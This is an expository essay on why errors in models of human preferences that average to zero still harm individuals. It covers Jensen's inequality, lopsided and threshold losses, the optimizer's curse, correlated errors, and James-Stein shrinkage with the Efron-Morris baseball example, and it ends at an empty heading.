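# When errors in modeling human preferences cancel on average but not for the individuals affected

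## The argument that unbiased errors do no harm

A human model is any rule, formula or trained system that predicts what a person prefers, needs or will choose. An opinion poll contains one, and so does a shop's recommendation page or an AI assistant that guesses how long an answer its user wants. Human models are often wrong about individuals. They can still be right on average, because the people for whom the prediction comes out too high may balance the people for whom it comes out too low. A familiar argument concludes from this balance that the errors do no harm. Laid out in steps, it runs:

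1. A human model's errors fall on both sides of the truth: too high for some people, too low for others.
2. Over the whole group, the errors average zero.
3. Only the total of the errors matters.
4. Therefore the errors do no harm.

Step 2 is a factual claim that someone with the right data could check. Step 3 depends on what the predictions are for and what counts as harm, so measuring the errors alone could not settle it. Step 1 adds little to the argument, because errors that average zero must fall on both sides unless they are all zero, and errors that fall on both sides can still average well above or below zero.

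### Terms, and an example with 100 people

The error for one person is the modeled value minus that person's true value, so +2 means the modeled value is 2 too high and −2 means it is 2 too low. Bias is the average error. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony use the word this way in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, and reserve "noise" for the variability of errors. Statisticians usually measure that variability by the variance, the average squared distance of the errors from their mean. Errors are unbiased when they average zero over a stated group of people, occasions or possible deployments. The group matters because the same errors can average zero over one group but not over another.

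Suppose an assistant sets a level of detail for each of 100 people. It picks a level 2 units too high for 50 of them and 2 units too low for the other 50. The errors sum to 50 × 2 + 50 × (−2) = 0, so their mean is zero, but their variance is 4. Nobody gets the level they want, but someone looking only at the mean error could not tell this assistant from one that got all 100 people right.

The errors in this example are also symmetric, meaning that an error is as likely to fall a given distance above the truth as the same distance below it. Symmetric errors average zero (provided they have an average at all), but errors can also average zero without being symmetric, as when 90 people get 1 unit too much and 10 people get 9 units too little. Those 10 people are very badly served, while the rest hardly notice. Whether the errors are symmetric matters when one large error hurts more than several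 small ones, or when too little hurts more than too much.

### Three senses of "cancel"

In the example, the errors cancel across people, which is useful to the assistant's operator. If the amount of text rises in proportion to the level of detail, the operator can forecast exactly how much text all 100 users will receive in total. The users don't benefit from this, because one user's surplus does not make up for another's shortfall.

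Errors might instead cancel across one person's many uses of the assistant. Suppose the assistant made an independent error at each use, +2 or −2 with equal chance. Over a year, each user's errors would average close to zero. Whether that compensates the user depends on what the errors do. An overcharge in March and an equal undercharge in April leave a bank account about where it was, but a condescending answer in April does not make up for a baffling one in March.

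This second kind of cancelling also requires each error to be independent of the earlier ones. If an assistant has a fixed wrong picture of a user and errs by +2 every time, the errors sum to +200 after 100 encounters. A formula normally makes fixed errors. In Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*, a radio interview, Kahneman points out that two computers running the same software on the same problem will give the same answer, and counts this as an advantage over human judges. This does make judgments more consistent, but it also removes the chance that errors affecting one person will even out. A language model that samples its words gives varying answers, but they vary around the model's own estimate of the user, even if that estimate is wrong.

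The third possibility is that errors cancel only across deployments that might have happened. Training on a different sample of people would have produced a different assistant with different mistakes. Suppose a coin toss before release decides which 50 of 100 users get 2 units too much and which 50 get 2 too little. Every user has an expected error of zero before the toss, but an actual error of 2 units after it. From this we can conclude only that the procedure favors nobody in advance, and nothing about the version in use. The errors need not even cancel across people. If the coin instead decides whether all 100 users get 2 units too much or all get 2 too little, the procedure is still unbiased, but each version it can produce is wrong about everybody in the same direction.

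A line from *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Cass Sunstein, comes close to this third sense: "a singular decision is a recurrent decision that happens only once" (quoted in LSE's *Book Review*, 2022). That is a good reason to apply statistical thinking to a one-off choice, but not to feel reassured by the other possible outcomes, since only one outcome happens. The reviewer concludes that the noise in such decisions adds up.

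### Galton's ox and Condorcet's jury

Much of the harmlessness argument's appeal comes from research on collective judgment. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) analyzed 787 legible entries from a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The median guess was 1207 lb, 0.8 percent above the ox's weight of 1198 lb. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) used the original worksheets to correct the weight to 1197 lb and the median to 1208 lb. The mean guess, which Galton published only after a reader wrote in about it, was also 1197 lb, so the crowd's average error was zero.

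It is also a real case of errors that are unbiased without being symmetric. The true weight is 353rd in the worksheets' ranked list of guesses, and only one contestant guessed it exactly, so 352 guesses were too low and 434 too high. The low guesses missed by more on average. Individual guesses were much less accurate than their average. A quarter of the contestants guessed 1162 lb or less and a quarter 1236 lb or more, so about half missed by at least 35 lb.

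*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) gives the intuitive explanation that estimates scatter evenly around the true value, so combining them cancels the errors. If *n* guesses are independent and unbiased, and each has a standard deviation of σ, then their average has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. Kahneman gives the example that averaging four independent judges cuts the noise by half, and averaging 100 cuts it by 90 percent. The statistician Karl Pearson later calculated a standard deviation of about 62 lb for Galton's guesses. Dividing by the square root of 787 gives roughly 2 lb, so the average of an independent and unbiased crowd should have landed within a few pounds of the truth, though hitting it exactly took a little luck.

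Other crowds have been less accurate. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) reports that in economic forecasting contests the crowd's mean missed the true value by 20 percent on average, and the median by 19 percent. Averaging guesses reduces random error but not bias, so a large crowd does not guarantee step 2.

The argument's other source is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. The chance that the majority is right then increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.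 If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent.

The argument is weakest in assuming that errors are independent. Voters who have seen the same misleading evidence tend to err together, even if they have never spoken to one another. Pivato proves in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2017) that Condorcet's and Galton's results can both hold despite a good deal of correlation, as long as the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. A single model that serves a million people may well fail that condition, because it can make the same mistake about all of them.

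*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) extends Condorcet's theorem from yes/no questions to quantities such as weights. Suppose that people judge independently and are equally reliable, and that each has a less than even chance of guessing too high and a less than even chance of guessing too low. Then the probability that the median guess is exactly right approaches 1 as the group grows. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic and show how to loosen some of them.

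They still assume that each question has one true answer, and this condition matters more for human models. Galton had 787 people guess the weight of one ox, whereas a human model is a single guesser estimating a different true value for each person. A wrong guess cost Galton's contestants only sixpence, but each user of the assistant has to live with the setting it picked for them, and nobody averages the 100 settings before they take effect.

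### The miracle of aggregation and Caplan's reply

Political scientists applied the same idea to voters. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, collected American opinion surveys going back to 1935 and found 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once. On 58 percent of those questions, collective opinion changed by less than 6 percentage points. This was surprising because earlier research had found individual citizens' answers to be ill-informed and unstable. Page and Shapiro suggest that random measurement errors and temporary changes of mind cancel out across respondents, so that a survey is far more accurate about the public than about any particular respondent.

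A survey is a model of people's preferences, and Page and Shapiro defend its accuracy only for the public as a whole. They do not need to claim more, because a government has to adopt one policy on an arms treaty and can do so without knowing what any given citizen thinks.

Such findings gave rise to an optimistic view of democracy known as the Miracle of Aggregation, which holds that very ignorant voters can still produce good results if their errors balance. In *Majorities Against Utility*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) argues that voters' errors are systematic and "compound rather than cancel". His earlier Cato Unbound essay, *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, sets out some of the evidence. In a survey of economists and the general public, 47 percent of the non-economists said that too many immigrants was a major reason the economy was not doing better, while 80 percent of the economists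 said it was no reason at all. Adjusting for income, job security, gender and race only mildly narrowed the overall gap between the two groups, and adjusting for party and ideology widened it a little.

Some of the evidence does not depend on treating economists as the measure of truth. One can object to that standard, and Caplan grants that experts have been wrong before. But when asked about the federal budget, 41 percent of Americans put foreign aid among its two largest items and only 14 percent put Social Security there, an error anyone can check against the published accounts. Caplan argues that people hold false political beliefs because a single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who believes whatever feels best suffers almost no harm from it.

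If Caplan is right, step 2 is false for voters, but the rest of the argument is untouched. In the lecture notes *Systematic Bias Versus the Miracle of Aggregation*, Caplan explains that if ignorance is random error, the average of millions of votes acts as if it were fully informed. Caplan adds "So far, so good", and only then asks why anyone should think the errors are random. For an election, it is reasonable to grant that random errors would do no harm. But Caplan's objection would not apply to a model of human preferences whose errors did average zero, and whether those errors harmed anyone would still be an open question.

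### Where the argument holds

The argument is sound when many estimates inform a single decision that depends only on their sum. Suppose a caterer predicts the appetite of each of 300 guests to decide how much rice to cook. The caterer may be wrong about every guest, but if the errors sum to zero, there is the right amount of rice in the pot and guests can serve themselves. If the caterer instead uses the same predictions to fill 300 plates in advance, the total is still right, but some guests go hungry while others leave food on the plate.

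A collective decision can be right even when the errors are somewhat biased. Caplan notes that when the choice is between war and peace, and peace is clearly better, an electorate that leans slightly too far toward war will still choose peace. A small bias directly shifts the result only when the options lie on a continuous scale.

Kahneman shows the limits of the argument with an example from insurance. Executives at one company expected two underwriters quoting a price to the same client to differ by about 10 percent, but the measured difference was 55 percent. A quote that is too high tends to lose the client to a competitor, and one that is too low may not cover the company's losses. If the company had several underwriters price each client and quoted the average, much of this noise would disappear, because the underwriters would be judging the same thing. But a premium that is too high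 for one client does not cancel one that is too low for another. Kahneman says the second error "just makes things worse". The clients also never agreed to have their premiums depend on which underwriter they happened to get.

The assistant with 100 users is in the same position as the underwriters, because each of the 100 settings it issues takes effect separately. Step 3 is true of the operator's forecast of total text, where a surplus for one user offsets a shortfall for another. It would be true of the users' welfare only if the errors helped one half of them exactly as much as they hurt the other half, but in the example both halves wanted something other than what they got.

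## Theory: why losses remain when errors average to zero

Users bear the losses that errors cause, not the errors themselves. The function *L*(*e*) gives the loss a person suffers from an error of size *e*, and *L*(0), the loss from a correct prediction, is set to zero. An error that benefits someone, such as an accidental undercharge, counts as a negative loss. When an assistant gives too much or too little detail, either error causes a positive loss, so the losses cannot cancel.

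### How much loss a zero average leaves

If the loss curve is smooth, a Taylor expansion approximates it near the truth:

*L*(*e*) ≈ *L*(0) + *L*′·*e* + ½·*L*″·*e*²

Here *L*′ is the slope of the curve at zero error and *L*″ is its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Now average both sides over the group. The average of *e* is the bias, and the average of *e*² is the squared bias plus the variance. When the bias is zero, this leaves

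average loss ≈ *L*(0) + ½·*L*″·Var(*e*)

When errors average to zero, the first-order term, which is proportional to the error, drops out of the average loss, but the variance term is unchanged. In the example of the assistant with 100 users, suppose the loss is the square of the error. Then *L*″ = 2, the variance is 4, and the average loss is ½ × 2 × 4 = 4. The losses therefore total 400 across the 100 users, even though the signed errors sum to 0.

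An assistant that gave all 100 people 2 units too much would also produce squared losses totaling 400, so users would be equally badly off with either assistant. Its errors would have zero variance and a squared bias of 4. The operator would notice the error at once, because total text would exceed the forecast by 200 units.

Jensen's inequality gives the general result without any approximation. If a loss curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never runs below the curve, then the average loss is at least as large as the loss from the average error. The two are equal only if the errors do not vary or the curve is straight over the range they cover. An overcharge and an undercharge can cancel in a bank account because the loss there is proportional to the money. Jensen's inequality also covers curves with a kink at zero, where they have no second derivative,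 such as the absolute size of the error. With that loss, the 100 users lose 200 in total.

The shape of the curve also determines which unbiased errors are worst. In the lopsided group from earlier, 90 people get 1 unit too much and 10 get 9 too little. Their absolute errors sum to 180, a little less than the 200 from errors of ±2. But their squared errors sum to 900, more than twice the 400 from errors of ±2, and the 10 people account for 810 of the 900.

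Biologists know Jensen's inequality as "the fallacy of the average", according to *Performance in a variable world* (Denny, 2019). Denny's example is an animal whose body temperature alternates between 21°C at night and 31°C by day. Its average metabolic rate is lower than its rate would be at a constant 26°C, because the curve of metabolic rate against temperature bends downward there. Widening the swing to 16°C and 36°C lowers the average further. Denny warns that the variance formula is reasonably accurate only when the variation is small relative to the range the animal can tolerate. For larger swings, it is safer to compute the performance at many individual temperatures and average the results. Similarly, when there are data on the individual losses from a model of human preferences, it is safer to average those losses than to infer them from the mean error.

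In *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error*, Li (2026) measured the gap between average and individual error by asking eight current AI models to estimate from photographs how much energy people had eaten. The photographs showed 802 meals from a feeding trial whose staff had weighed the food before and after. When shown both the full and the finished tray, GPT-6.1 sol overestimated total intake by only 1.2 percent, but its typical error on a single meal was 19.5 percent of the average meal. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate model over whole days, but its limits of agreement, the range that should contain the errors for about 95 percent of days, ran from 28 percent too low to 27 percent too high. On a median day of 2,017 kcal, that is more than 500 kcal in either direction.

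Li also found two mistakes that nearly offset each other over the whole sample. Given only the photograph taken before the meal, Claude Sonnet 5.5 underestimated the food on the tray and did not account for the food people left. Its estimate of total intake was off by 0.9 percent, but its typical error per meal was 24.2 percent. When someone eats everything, there are no leftovers to account for, so nothing offsets the underestimate.

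### Lopsided losses

Errors of the same size can do different amounts of harm depending on their direction. Suppose that a person loses 5 for each unit too little and 1 for each unit too much. For the 100 users with errors of ±2, the 50 who get too little lose 500 in total and the 50 who get too much lose 100. If every setting is raised by 2 units, half the users get exactly what they want and the other half get 4 units too much. The total loss falls from 600 to 200, even though the average error is now +2. An unbiased model is therefore the wrong target when losses are lopsided. However, the 50 users who already had too much now lose twice as much as before.

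Warfarin prevents strokes by slowing blood clotting, and too little of it seems to do more damage than too much. Doctors monitor it with a blood test called the INR and, for most patients with an irregular heartbeat, aim for a value between 2 and 3. Nelson, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Out-of-range INR values and outcomes among new warfarin patients*, followed 34,346 American veterans who had just started the drug. Strokes caused by clots occurred at a rate of 10.3 per 100 patient-years below the range, 1.3 within it and 0.72 above it. Major bleeding, the main danger of an overdose, occurred at rates of 4.6, 1.6 and 2.6. With the other three outcomes they tracked (acute coronary syndrome, mini-strokes and clots elsewhere in the body), the combined rates were about 33 below the range, 5.1 within it and 5.2 above it.

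The true imbalance may be smaller. Oddly, patients with too little of a blood thinner bled the most, and Nelson and colleagues suggest that doctors may have cut the dose in response to a bleed. They also estimated INR values between tests by drawing a straight line from one result to the next, so they did not know the value on the day of an event. The categories "below 2" and "above 3" also do not represent equal distances from the target. Still, an average INR of 2.5 across a clinic would not help the patients at 1.5.

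Designers can build this imbalance into a decision rule. *Improving safety of the continual reassessment method via a modified allocation rule*, a paper on trials that search for a tolerable dose of a new drug, proposes a penalty that grows faster when the risk of serious side effects is above the target than when it is below. Suppose the target is 30 percent, and the two available doses have risks of 20 and 40 percent. Both have the same squared distance from the target, but with the paper's asymmetry parameter at 0.5, the penalties are about 0.031 and 0.034, so the trial uses the safer dose.

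The stage at which the designer does this matters. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, study software that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, assuming that a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They found that training on unweighted errors and then adjusting the finished predictions for this ratio worked better than the obvious approach of training with errors weighted 99 to 1. It did better even by the weighted measure, in every run and at every stage of training. They attribute this to the heavy weight pushing nearly all predictions toward pneumonia, so that learning to tell intermediate cases apart improves the training score very little. A second test, on a standard set of labeled images, gave the same result. For models of human preferences, this favors estimating what the person wants as accurately as possible, and only then deciding on which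 side to err.

### Thresholds and irreversible outcomes

Some losses are zero until an error passes a limit, then jump. Suppose a budgeting app tells customers how much they can spend before payday, and the bank charges $30 if the account goes below zero. A customer who keeps a $20 cushion pays nothing unless the app overstates the safe amount by more than $20. If the app's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $10, this happens 2.3 percent of the time, for an expected fee of $0.68. Doubling the standard deviation to $20 raises the expected fee sevenfold to $4.76, and at $40 it is $9.26. The bank does not refund earlier fees in months when the app understates the safe amount. A welfare agency that demands repayment whenever an income estimate crosses a limit imposes the same kind of loss.

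The variance formula wrongly predicts no loss here because the loss curve is flat around the truth, with zero slope and zero curvature. Actual losses depend on how often errors reach the limit, which is determined by the tail of the error distribution and the size of each person's cushion. Two customers with identical errors can fare very differently if one has $20 to spare and the other has $200.

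When some errors do permanent damage, using a system more often makes a person more likely to be harmed, even as their average error approaches zero. Suppose a system's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and that any error above +3 does permanent damage. The chance of such an error on a single use is about 1 in 740. After 1,000 independent uses, a person's average error will almost certainly be within 0.1 of zero, but the chance of at least one damaging error is 74 percent.

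In automated insulin delivery, harm rises faster with overdosing than with underdosing, the reverse of warfarin. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* explains that an overestimated dose can cause fatally low blood sugar, whereas an underestimated one contributes to blood vessel damage over years. If an overdose kills a patient, a lower dose the next day cannot offset the error.

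A population average can hide losses to individuals, as Denny's example of animals and temperature shows. Denny assumes that an animal dies if its temperature ever leaves the viable range, so variation over time narrows the range of average temperatures at which one animal can survive. But variation among animals widens the range for the population. Even when the average temperature is outside the viable range, a few animals stay within it, so the species persists although most of its members die.

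### The optimizer's curse

So far the model's estimates have been unbiased, and the trouble has come from the losses. But using the estimates to choose among options can also introduce bias. Suppose an assistant scores several restaurants for a user and recommends the one with the highest score. Even if each score is right on average, the highest score will be too high on average, because a restaurant is more likely to come top if the assistant has overrated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

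In the simplest case, two restaurants are equally good, and the assistant independently scores each one either 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal chance. At least one score is too high three times out of four, so the winning score is on average 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1 too high. If the errors are instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the winning score among equally good options is too high by an average of 0.56 with 2 options, 1.54 with 10, and 2.51 with 100.

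*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof, which also covers options of unequal value, that the chosen option's estimate is on average no lower than its true value. The option with the highest estimate is chosen, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, while its true value is no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. For the best option that difference averages zero, because its estimate is unbiased and it was not picked for its estimate, so the average for the chosen option cannot be below zero. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives the result from Jensen's inequality: taking the maximum of several numbers is a convex operation, so the average of the maximum is at least the maximum of the averages.

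Overestimating the value of the chosen option leads to disappointment, but that option may still be the best one. Berman and colleagues measure bad choices separately, as regret, which they define as the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one. The table gives the overestimate and the regret for two options whose estimates have independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.

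| Gap between true values | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of choosing the worse option | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | none is worse | 0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 24% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 8% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 2% | 0.05 |

The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good, so the choice does not matter. Regret is largest when the gap between them is about as large as the noise. With three options, the overestimate follows a similar pattern, although the original article understated its size. In a correction to that article, Smith and Winkler (2007) raised the overestimate for options spaced 1 apart from 0.22 to 0.54, where the chance of choosing the best option is 73 percent.

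If the estimates are equally noisy and the assistant knows nothing else about the options, no rule does better than picking the highest estimate, and the regret in the table is due to noise. The curse leads to an avoidably worse choice when some estimates are noisier than others. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* describes how an uncertain option can be ranked above a better one. For example, an assistant might know for certain that a user's regular restaurant is worth 1, and also be considering nine unfamiliar restaurants that are each really worth 0 but whose estimates have unit noise. At least one of the nine will score above 1 about 79 percent of the time, and the user then gets a worse dinner. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian remedy, which pulls each estimate toward what one would have expected beforehand, and pulls the noisier estimates further. Ben-Haim objects that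 somebody has to supply those prior expectations.

The winner's curse can be large in systems that make a separate choice for every person. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the placement of refugees in 43 American locations. Each refugee's chance of a job depended half on the person and half on the place, and no refugee was especially suited to any particular place. Since every location was full, no assignment could raise total employment. They trained prediction models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to place 1,000 more, and then used the same models to estimate the gains, which came out at around 60 percent. Accuracy and calibration checks do not reveal the problem because they measure average performance, while the placement step favors the combinations of person and place that the model happens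 to overrate. Bastani and colleagues do not conclude that real placement programs are useless, and they note that one research team has since established gains by a method that avoids the problem.

For the agency in the simulation, the curse is only a disappointment, since total employment is the same as before. But the model's errors send some refugees to places with worse job prospects than they would otherwise have had, while others get the better places, even though the model predicted a benefit for everyone.

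Repeated selection can increase the losses further. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test. They prove that if every rewrite is slightly harmful and each test uses fresh questions, performance drifts downward while every accepted rewrite appears to be an improvement. Their preregistered experiments reused the same questions and did not show this decline. However, the final score on 16 test questions exceeded accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

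### Independent and shared errors

The optimizer's curse arises only when errors differ between options. Suppose that, in the earlier example of two equally good restaurants, the assistant overrates both by the same amount half the time and underrates both by that amount the other half. The winning score is then right on average, and the ranking is unaffected. An error common to all of one person's options does not harm that person's choice, although errors shared by many people can still do damage.

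Each of the 100 users again has an error of +2 or −2. If the errors are independent, the variance of their total is 100 × 4 = 400, so the total has a standard deviation of 20. If a single draw decides everyone's error, the total is either +200 or −200 and its standard deviation is 200.

Even a weak correlation between users' errors can make the total error much larger. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is *n*σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). For a million users with errors of ±2, the total has a standard deviation of 2,000, or 0.002 per user, if the errors are independent. A correlation of just 0.01 raises the total's standard deviation to 200,000. A statistician could easily miss a correlation that small in a sample of a few hundred users.

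Independent errors do less harm than shared ones if people are affected by the total error, but not if each person's loss depends only on their own error. Suppose a clinic uses a model to predict how many minutes each of 100 patients will need with the doctors, and each prediction is 2 minutes off. If each patient's loss is the square of their own error, the losses add up to 400 whether the errors are independent or shared. But patients and doctors are also affected by the day's schedule, which depends on the total error. The schedule is typically off by about 20 minutes if the errors are independent, but by 3 hours and 20 minutes if they are shared, in which case either the last patients go home unseen or the doctors sit idle.

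Thresholds produce a similar contrast between independent and shared errors. Suppose each of 100 people is equally likely to receive an error of +2, which triggers a penalty, or −2, which does not. The expected number of people penalized is 50 whether the errors are independent or shared. With independent errors, nearly every version of the system would penalize between 40 and 60 people. With a shared error, half the possible versions would penalize nobody and the other half would penalize all 100. Per-deployment harm therefore needs separate attention, because the average over versions that might have been released is 50 even when no single version would penalize 50 people.

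The same error can also recur across one person's encounters with a model. Asking a language model the same question several times and averaging the answers reduces only the error that varies between answers. *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management* (Wang, Lane and Waki, 2026) measured both the varying and the persisting parts in GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, both older models. The study used 20 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same meal from different angles or with the dishes rearranged, and requested nutrient estimates 60 times per photograph. The average squared difference between estimates for the two photographs equals the squared gap between their average estimates plus the variances of the repeated answers. Averaging more answers shrinks the variance but not the gap. GPT-5.1 was less consistent than GPT-4o, mainly because its estimates shifted more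 between photographs.

Wang and colleagues did not compare the estimates with the true contents of the meals, so an error common to both photographs would not show up in their figures. Li's feeding trial had the true values, and repeated requests changed the typical error by at most 1.4 percentage points. All eight models, from three companies, underestimated protein, so a user who switched from one to another would have got an error in the same direction.

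### When small errors are harmless, and when they add up

The mathematics also supports the harmlessness argument when errors are small. A person's loss is lowest at the setting that suits them best. If the loss curve is smooth, its slope *L*′ is zero there, so a small error around that setting causes only a second-order loss. With squared losses, an error of 2 causes a loss of 4 and an error of 0.2 causes a loss of 0.04, so making the error ten times smaller makes the loss a hundred times smaller. If an assistant is very slightly wrong about how long an answer should be, it is close enough to the truth to say that the error does no harm.

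This defense applies to each person separately, so it doesn't depend on errors cancelling and would work just as well if every error were in the same direction. It requires small errors and a smooth loss. With an absolute loss, which has a kink at zero, an error ten times smaller is only ten times less harmful, and near a threshold a tiny error can do as much harm as a big one. The setting must also be near the best one for that person. If someone's assistant already gives far too much detail, the loss curve is steep, and a little more detail causes a first-order loss.

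Even when all of these conditions hold, the aggregate effect may not be small. *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?* (1985), by the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen, gives an example. A firm that is slow to change its prices after a change in the money supply may lose very little, because its old price is still close to its best one, so it has little reason to correct the mistake. But if many firms are equally slow, the effect on output and employment across the economy can be first-order, or roughly proportional to the original shock.

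Suppose a model sets the heating in 100 homes that share an electricity supply, and sets it 0.1 units too high in all of them. With squared losses, each household loses 0.01 from its own wrong setting. The total excess is 10 units, and if each unit strains the supply enough to add 0.05 to every household's loss, each household loses another 0.5, which is 50 times as much. Most of the harm here comes from the error in the total, unlike in the 100-user example, where the total looked fine and the individuals bore the harm. This depends on the homes sharing the same error. If the 100 errors were independent, each +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance, the total would typically be off by about 1 unit in either direction, and the loss from strain would average out to zero.

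## Theory: pooled estimates that help the group and hurt the exceptional

One remedy for the optimizer's curse is to pull noisy estimates toward a prior expectation, which somebody has to supply. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein found a way to improve a group of estimates without one. When a model estimates three or more quantities together, pulling all the estimates toward a common value by the right amount lowers their total expected squared error, whatever the true values are. This method, called shrinkage, improves the estimates as a group but can make them much worse for people who are unlike the rest.

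### Stein's paradox

Suppose a model has one measurement of each of *k* quantities, and the measurements have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. That estimate is unbiased, with an expected squared error of 1 per quantity and *k* in total. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, proved that when *k* is at least 3, another rule has a lower expected total for every possible set of true values. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a simple rule of this kind:

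estimate of quantity *i* = *m* + (1 − (*k* − 2)/*S*) × (*x*ᵢ − *m*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the measurement, *m* is any value fixed in advance, and *S* is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and *m*. With *k* = 12 quantities and *S* = 40, (*k* − 2)/*S* is 10/40, so each estimate moves a quarter of the way from its measurement to *m*.

If every true value equals *m*, the total expected error is only 2, no matter how many quantities there are. If the true values are far from *m*, *S* is large, the pull is weak, and the total is only slightly below *k*. In practice, *m* is often the average of the measurements. Then *k* − 3 replaces *k* − 2, and the rule needs at least four quantities.

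Shrinkage works because noise spreads measurements out. The expected value of *S* is the sum of the squared true distances from *m*, plus *k*, so the measurements tend to lie farther from *m* than the true values do. An extreme measurement is usually extreme partly by luck, as with the top-scoring restaurant.

If the model moves one estimate a small fraction ε of the way to *m*, the variance falls from 1 to (1 − ε)², a drop of about 2ε, while the squared bias rises from zero to only ε²*d*², where *d* is the true distance from *m*. A small enough pull therefore reduces the expected squared error of any single estimate, but how small it must be depends on *d*, which is unknown. For the total error across several quantities, the best fraction is *k* divided by (*k* + the sum of the *d*²), and the model can estimate this fraction from the data because *S* is an estimate of the denominator.

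### Eighteen baseball players

In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) tried the method on 18 major league baseball players. They used each player's batting average (hits divided by official attempts, or at-bats) over his first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. They included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because they expected an extreme player to be a hard test.

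After converting the averages to a scale where the noise has a variance of about 1, they moved every prediction 79 percent of the way toward the group's average, equivalent to a batting average of .265. Total squared error on the converted scale fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the predictions improved for 15 of the 18 players. The table shows the three players whose predictions got worse, along with Thurman Munson, whose early average was the most misleading.

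| Player | First 45 at-bats | Pooled prediction | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .259 | .230 |
| Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |

Clemente's early average was .054 too high and his pooled prediction .056 too low, so pooling hardly changed the size of the error. For Rodriguez, a weak hitter whose early average happened to be nearly right, pooling raised the error from .004 to .028.

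Clemente's case is still more worrying, because his pooled error is systematic. If the season were replayed many times, his early averages would fall on both sides of his true ability, but his pooled predictions would nearly always fall below it. Efron (2010) named this the Clemente problem in *The Future of Indirect Evidence* and described Clemente as "learning too much from the experience of others".

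Total error can be low even when the estimates reflect little about individuals. Pericchi and Perez (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*. By their figures, predicting .265 for all 18 players would have produced less than a third of the squared error that the early averages did.

Each player's early average is an unbiased estimate, and James and Stein note that when errors are normally distributed, no unbiased rule has a lower total expected error than the plain measurements. The pooled estimates are biased, yet their total error was much lower. Unbiasedness and low harm are therefore separate aims, and a designer who insists on unbiased estimates may have to accept more total error.

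The pooled predictions are too low for good hitters and too high for weak ones, but these biases cancel across the group. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a slightly different version of the calculation, in which the early averages, the pooled predictions and the players' later averages all have a mean of .265.

### How much one person can lose

Suppose an assistant estimates how much detail each of 100 users prefers from one noisy measurement per user, again with a variance of 1. Ninety-nine of them want exactly the level *m*, and the last wants 10 units more. *S* is then about 100 + 10² = 200, so the James–Stein formula moves every estimate about halfway to *m*. The expected squared error falls from 1 to about 0.25 for each of the 99, but rises from 1 to about 25 for the last user, whose setting is now about 5 units too low. The total falls from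 100 to about 50, and about half of what remains comes from the last user.

This is close to the worst case. Efron and Morris warn that pooling can multiply the risk for one quantity, meaning its expected squared error, by up to about *k*/4, which is 25 for 100 users. The increase is largest for a user about √*k* standard deviations of noise away from everyone else. A closer user loses less because the same pull moves the estimate a shorter distance, and a much more distant user makes *S* so large that the pull weakens for everybody. For a million users the maximum is about 250,000, but reaching it would take a user 1,000 standard deviations of noise away from an otherwise uniform population.

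Shrinkage also worsens estimates for milder outliers. The textbook chapter reports 1,000 simulations with ten true values, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Shrinkage toward zero reduced the average squared error for all nine and cut the total from 10.12 to 8.13, but it nearly doubled the error for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04.

Whether such a loss matters depends on what the numbers measure. Efron (2010), in *Rejoinder*, asks readers to imagine that the baseball table shows cure rates for 18 experimental drugs against a horrible disease. Shrinking the best drug's estimated cure rate from .400 to .294 then seems less attractive. The drug would still rank first, since shrinkage by a fixed proportion preserves the order, but it might look worse than an existing treatment that cures 32 percent of patients.

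### Protecting the exceptional

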